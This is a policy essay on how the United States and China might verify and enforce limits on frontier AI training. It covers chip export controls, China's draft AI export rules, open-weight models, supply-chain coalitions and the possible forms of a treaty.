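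Research is harder to police than hardware. Researchers at MIRI estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview. Interviews will reveal less as AI agents take over more of the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers automatically screening all user prompts and model outputs for forbidden work. Many people would object to that even if no foreign government were involved. The paper also concedes that chip monitoring cannot detect discoveries made in small secret data centres, though it could stop anyone from applying them in the largest known ones.

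The best reply to these objections is that verification only has to make cheating on a useful scale risky enough that a government prefers not to try. If three independent methods each had an even chance of exposing a secret site in a given year, the site would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers for this reason. However, a government that kept its staff loyal and its site small might defeat several methods at once, in which case the chance of detection would be lower than this calculation suggests.

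On this evidence, the two countries could start with existing methods and verify a high ceiling on training for perhaps two or three years, but they could not yet verify a permanent halt. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how each government would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home, which is most of the problem for Washington and Beijing.

### The American lead and the chip controls

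The United States would give up more than China under an equal limit, because it is ahead. MIRI's draft lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American official could take that estimate as a reason to reject a limit, because the lead is too small to risk, or to accept one, because the lead is too small to be worth much.

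Washington protects its lead mainly by restricting access to chips. The Commerce Department tightened those restrictions with a new rule, released as Trump left for China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule closes a gap in Washington's export controls, which already restricted sales of the best chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia over the internet. Since 2009 American officials had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026 the department had confirmed that its licence requirement also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies,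 according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), but that guidance was about shipping chips to them.

Under the new rule, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 chips that each perform 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Exporters also need licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China.

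The Commerce Department's export control bureau said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release (BIS, 2026). The Treasury, under Scott Bessent, also leads the AI dialogue with China. Chinese officials could reasonably see it as bad faith for the same department to discuss shared risks with them while cutting off their computing power. The arrangement could also make a bargain easier, because Bessent has a say over both the talks and the rule.

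The timing of the new chip restrictions may have had little to do with Xi. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Trump often takes punitive technology measures before such meetings, but also that the Commerce Department was under pressure at home for failing to stop chip smuggling. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) described an administration divided over chip sales and preparing for a possible Chinese response. In September Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington ignored that advice, but the meeting went ahead and Trump came home talking about joint safety rules. New controls therefore do not necessarily prevent talks, though they may still prevent a deal.

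American policy is also less rigid than the rule suggests. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's newest, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* describes the case-by-case licensing that followed. If Washington is willing to relax a control in return for money, it might also do so in return for inspections. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that reliable checks on how customers use exported chips could replace some blanket bans. Such checks would give China access to computing power while letting the United States see how Chinese companies used it.

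*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* adds that tools for enforcing export controls could later serve an international agreement. The same technology could work for both purposes, but China may resist any tool that was first used to keep chips from it.

### China's own controls

China has begun to write its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website or app. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026)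 that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft makes it harder for Beijing to justify its complaints about American barriers. A government that licenses its own AI exports on security grounds has accepted that such controls can be legitimate, so its dispute with Washington is about how far they should go. That may help negotiators, because each side would have controls it could offer to relax. The controls could also give both governments another way to punish each other when talks go badly.

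### Models that nobody can recall

A ceiling on training does not restrict open-weight models that developers have already published and cannot recall. If one proved dangerous, the two governments would have to control how people everywhere used their computers, which is far more intrusive than monitoring a few hundred data centres. Scher and colleagues therefore want limits in place before anyone trains such a model.

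China would give up more than the United States under a ban on publishing powerful models, because its best companies publish theirs. Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the best American models.

The size of the largest models gives some protection. Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so running the model at normal speed would take about 35 chips. That is more than MIRI's draft would allow outside a monitored building. This protection will weaken because users can compress a model or run it slowly from ordinary computer memory, and smaller models keep improving.

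A ban on publishing new models above some level of capability would be unusually easy to verify. A developer cannot publish a model secretly, and the other government could download and test it the same day. But thousands of people may have copies by the time a violation is discovered, so the rule would need to require testing before publication and give officials the power to block a release.

Neither country clearly has such a test in its export law. The November US rule removed a 2025 classification that would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but Washington had never enforced it. China's October draft exempts already public technology and promises simplified licences for open-source exports. If a new open-weight release needed even a simplified licence, Chinese officials would have a chance to stop a dangerous one. So far they have presented the simpler process as a way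 to let releases continue.

### Pax Silica and the American alternative to the UN

Most of Washington's international AI policy concerns supply and growth. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, which the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China over the supply chains behind AI. The members' founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

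That month nearly three dozen countries also signed a Pax Silica declaration on AI that favours "pro-growth policies over strict regulations", in the words of MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In September the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. He was therefore defending a position that many other governments had endorsed.

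In mid-November the United States, India and eight other countries signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, to protect AI supply chains. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat this as a shared task. The declaration provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

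On 16 November, a reporter asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning whether the declaration would affect the coming summit. She said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles, China News Service reported. She then said only that the two sides were in contact about the summit. Beijing disliked the declaration but did not let it affect the meeting.

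Pax Silica could help with verification. A registry would need sales records from the countries that make chips and chip-making machines, and many of them already belong to Pax Silica. If these countries can keep chips from China, they can also tell an inspectorate where the chips went. But China would have to trust that information, and it isn't a member. It would probably ask to join, or to have its own inspectors in the factories.

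Washington's rejection of UN-centred rules is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because the UN would struggle to enforce a limit on two countries that each have a Security Council veto. Trump has also distinguished global rules, which he rejects, from rules he might write with Xi. In June 2026 his administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, both of which Xiao says stress testing frontier models. If the administration wants these tests at home, it has no reason in principle to refuse them in a treaty.

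Ratification could be harder than persuading Trump. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. A president can make an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor can usually abandon it, and Chinese negotiators will remember how quickly Trump dropped agreements that earlier presidents had signed. A middle course is for Congress to approve an agreement by joint resolution, which needs only ordinary majorities in both houses. Congress did this in 1972 for the SALT I limits on missile launchers.

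### Taiwan, hacking and copied models

Taiwan makes the chips that a registry would have to count. Beijing claims the island as its territory and would object to any treaty that treated its government as a party, yet inspectors would find it hard to work without TSMC's records. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear plants in Taiwan, which is not a member, and describes its dealings with the authorities there as non-governmental. A chip inspectorate could deal with TSMC on the same basis. The agreement would still fail if a blockade or a war stopped the factories.

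Suspicion of hacking affects verification more directly, because a monitoring device in a rival's data centre could also hide a listening device. Each country already suspects the other's technology. Xiao reports that China's national database of software flaws announced what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and that the Chinese company Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and of network-connected power inverters.

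Engineers can reduce the risk of inspections exposing secrets by designing equipment that reveals little. Both governments could inspect a device before installing it, and it could report only whether a declared training run matched the evidence, without copying the model. Each government would still have to trust that its own experts had found every way the other side could exploit the device. Neither defence ministry is likely to accept that risk soon for a data centre that also does military work.

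The dispute over copying concerns distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. After the release of Kimi K3, Americans argued over whether Chinese companies had built their models this way. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards, according to Xiao.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, would trouble a treaty because it takes much less computing than training from scratch and might stay below the treaty's compute ceiling. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10^23 operations for further training of an existing model. But distillation also weakens the American argument that China would race ahead during a pause. That argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that China is merely copying. If Chinese companies depend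 on copying American models, a pause at the American frontier would slow them too, because they would have no newer models to copy.

Xiao faults both governments. The US wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat. China asks for serious technical talks but, as of September, had not published an agenda, so the Americans had to propose most of the subjects.

### Two countries, a small group or everyone

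A binding agreement could take one of three forms, and none of them does well on every test.

| Form | Enforceability | Coverage | Risk that a third state breaks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Each can retaliate directly, but nobody stands above them | Most of today's frontier developers | Low at first, high within a few years |
| Those two plus the chip-making countries and a few others | Members can also cut off a violator's chips | Most developers and nearly all new chips | Lower while few countries can make advanced chips |
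| Universal treaty | Weak against great powers with a veto | Every country that joins | Lowest on paper, but depends on the holdouts |

A bilateral deal would be the quickest to negotiate and the simplest to enforce. If inspectors found a secret Chinese data centre, the United States could resume its own training the next day, and both sides would know that in advance. The threat would deter cheating only while each government preferred mutual restraint to a race. The deal also would not bind other countries. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that a US-China halt without global enforcement would lose its effect in a couple of years, as the next most advanced country caught up.

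The worked example suggests that an agreement between only the United States and China would leave a growing number of other governments and companies unrestrained. Few of them could assemble 290,000 advanced chips in one place, but after four years of threefold annual gains in efficiency they would need only 3,600, which many governments and medium-sized companies could buy.

A universal treaty would solve that problem if every country joined and complied. It would also fit China's argument that a few countries should not write the rules for the rest, and China could use WAICO to recruit developing countries. But nearly 200 governments would take years to agree, and many would ask for access to AI in return for accepting limits on models they could not build anyway. The computing power needed to build a dangerous model would fall throughout the negotiations.

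A small group looks like the best compromise. Its members would include the United States, China, and the countries whose companies make advanced processors, memory and chip-printing machines. They could refuse to sell chips to any country that did not accept monitoring. China's membership matters because a country that the group had cut off could otherwise turn to Chinese chip makers, and the group's refusal would have less effect as those companies improved.

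MIRI's draft is similar. It gives control to an executive council that would start with the United States and China and could admit other members later, and it begins with confidence-building measures before any limits. It also allows sanctions against holdouts and stronger action to disrupt a dangerous project. Such powers might work against a small country that depends on imported chips. Russia has nuclear weapons and close ties to Beijing, so the group would have to rely mostly on persuasion there, most of it by China.
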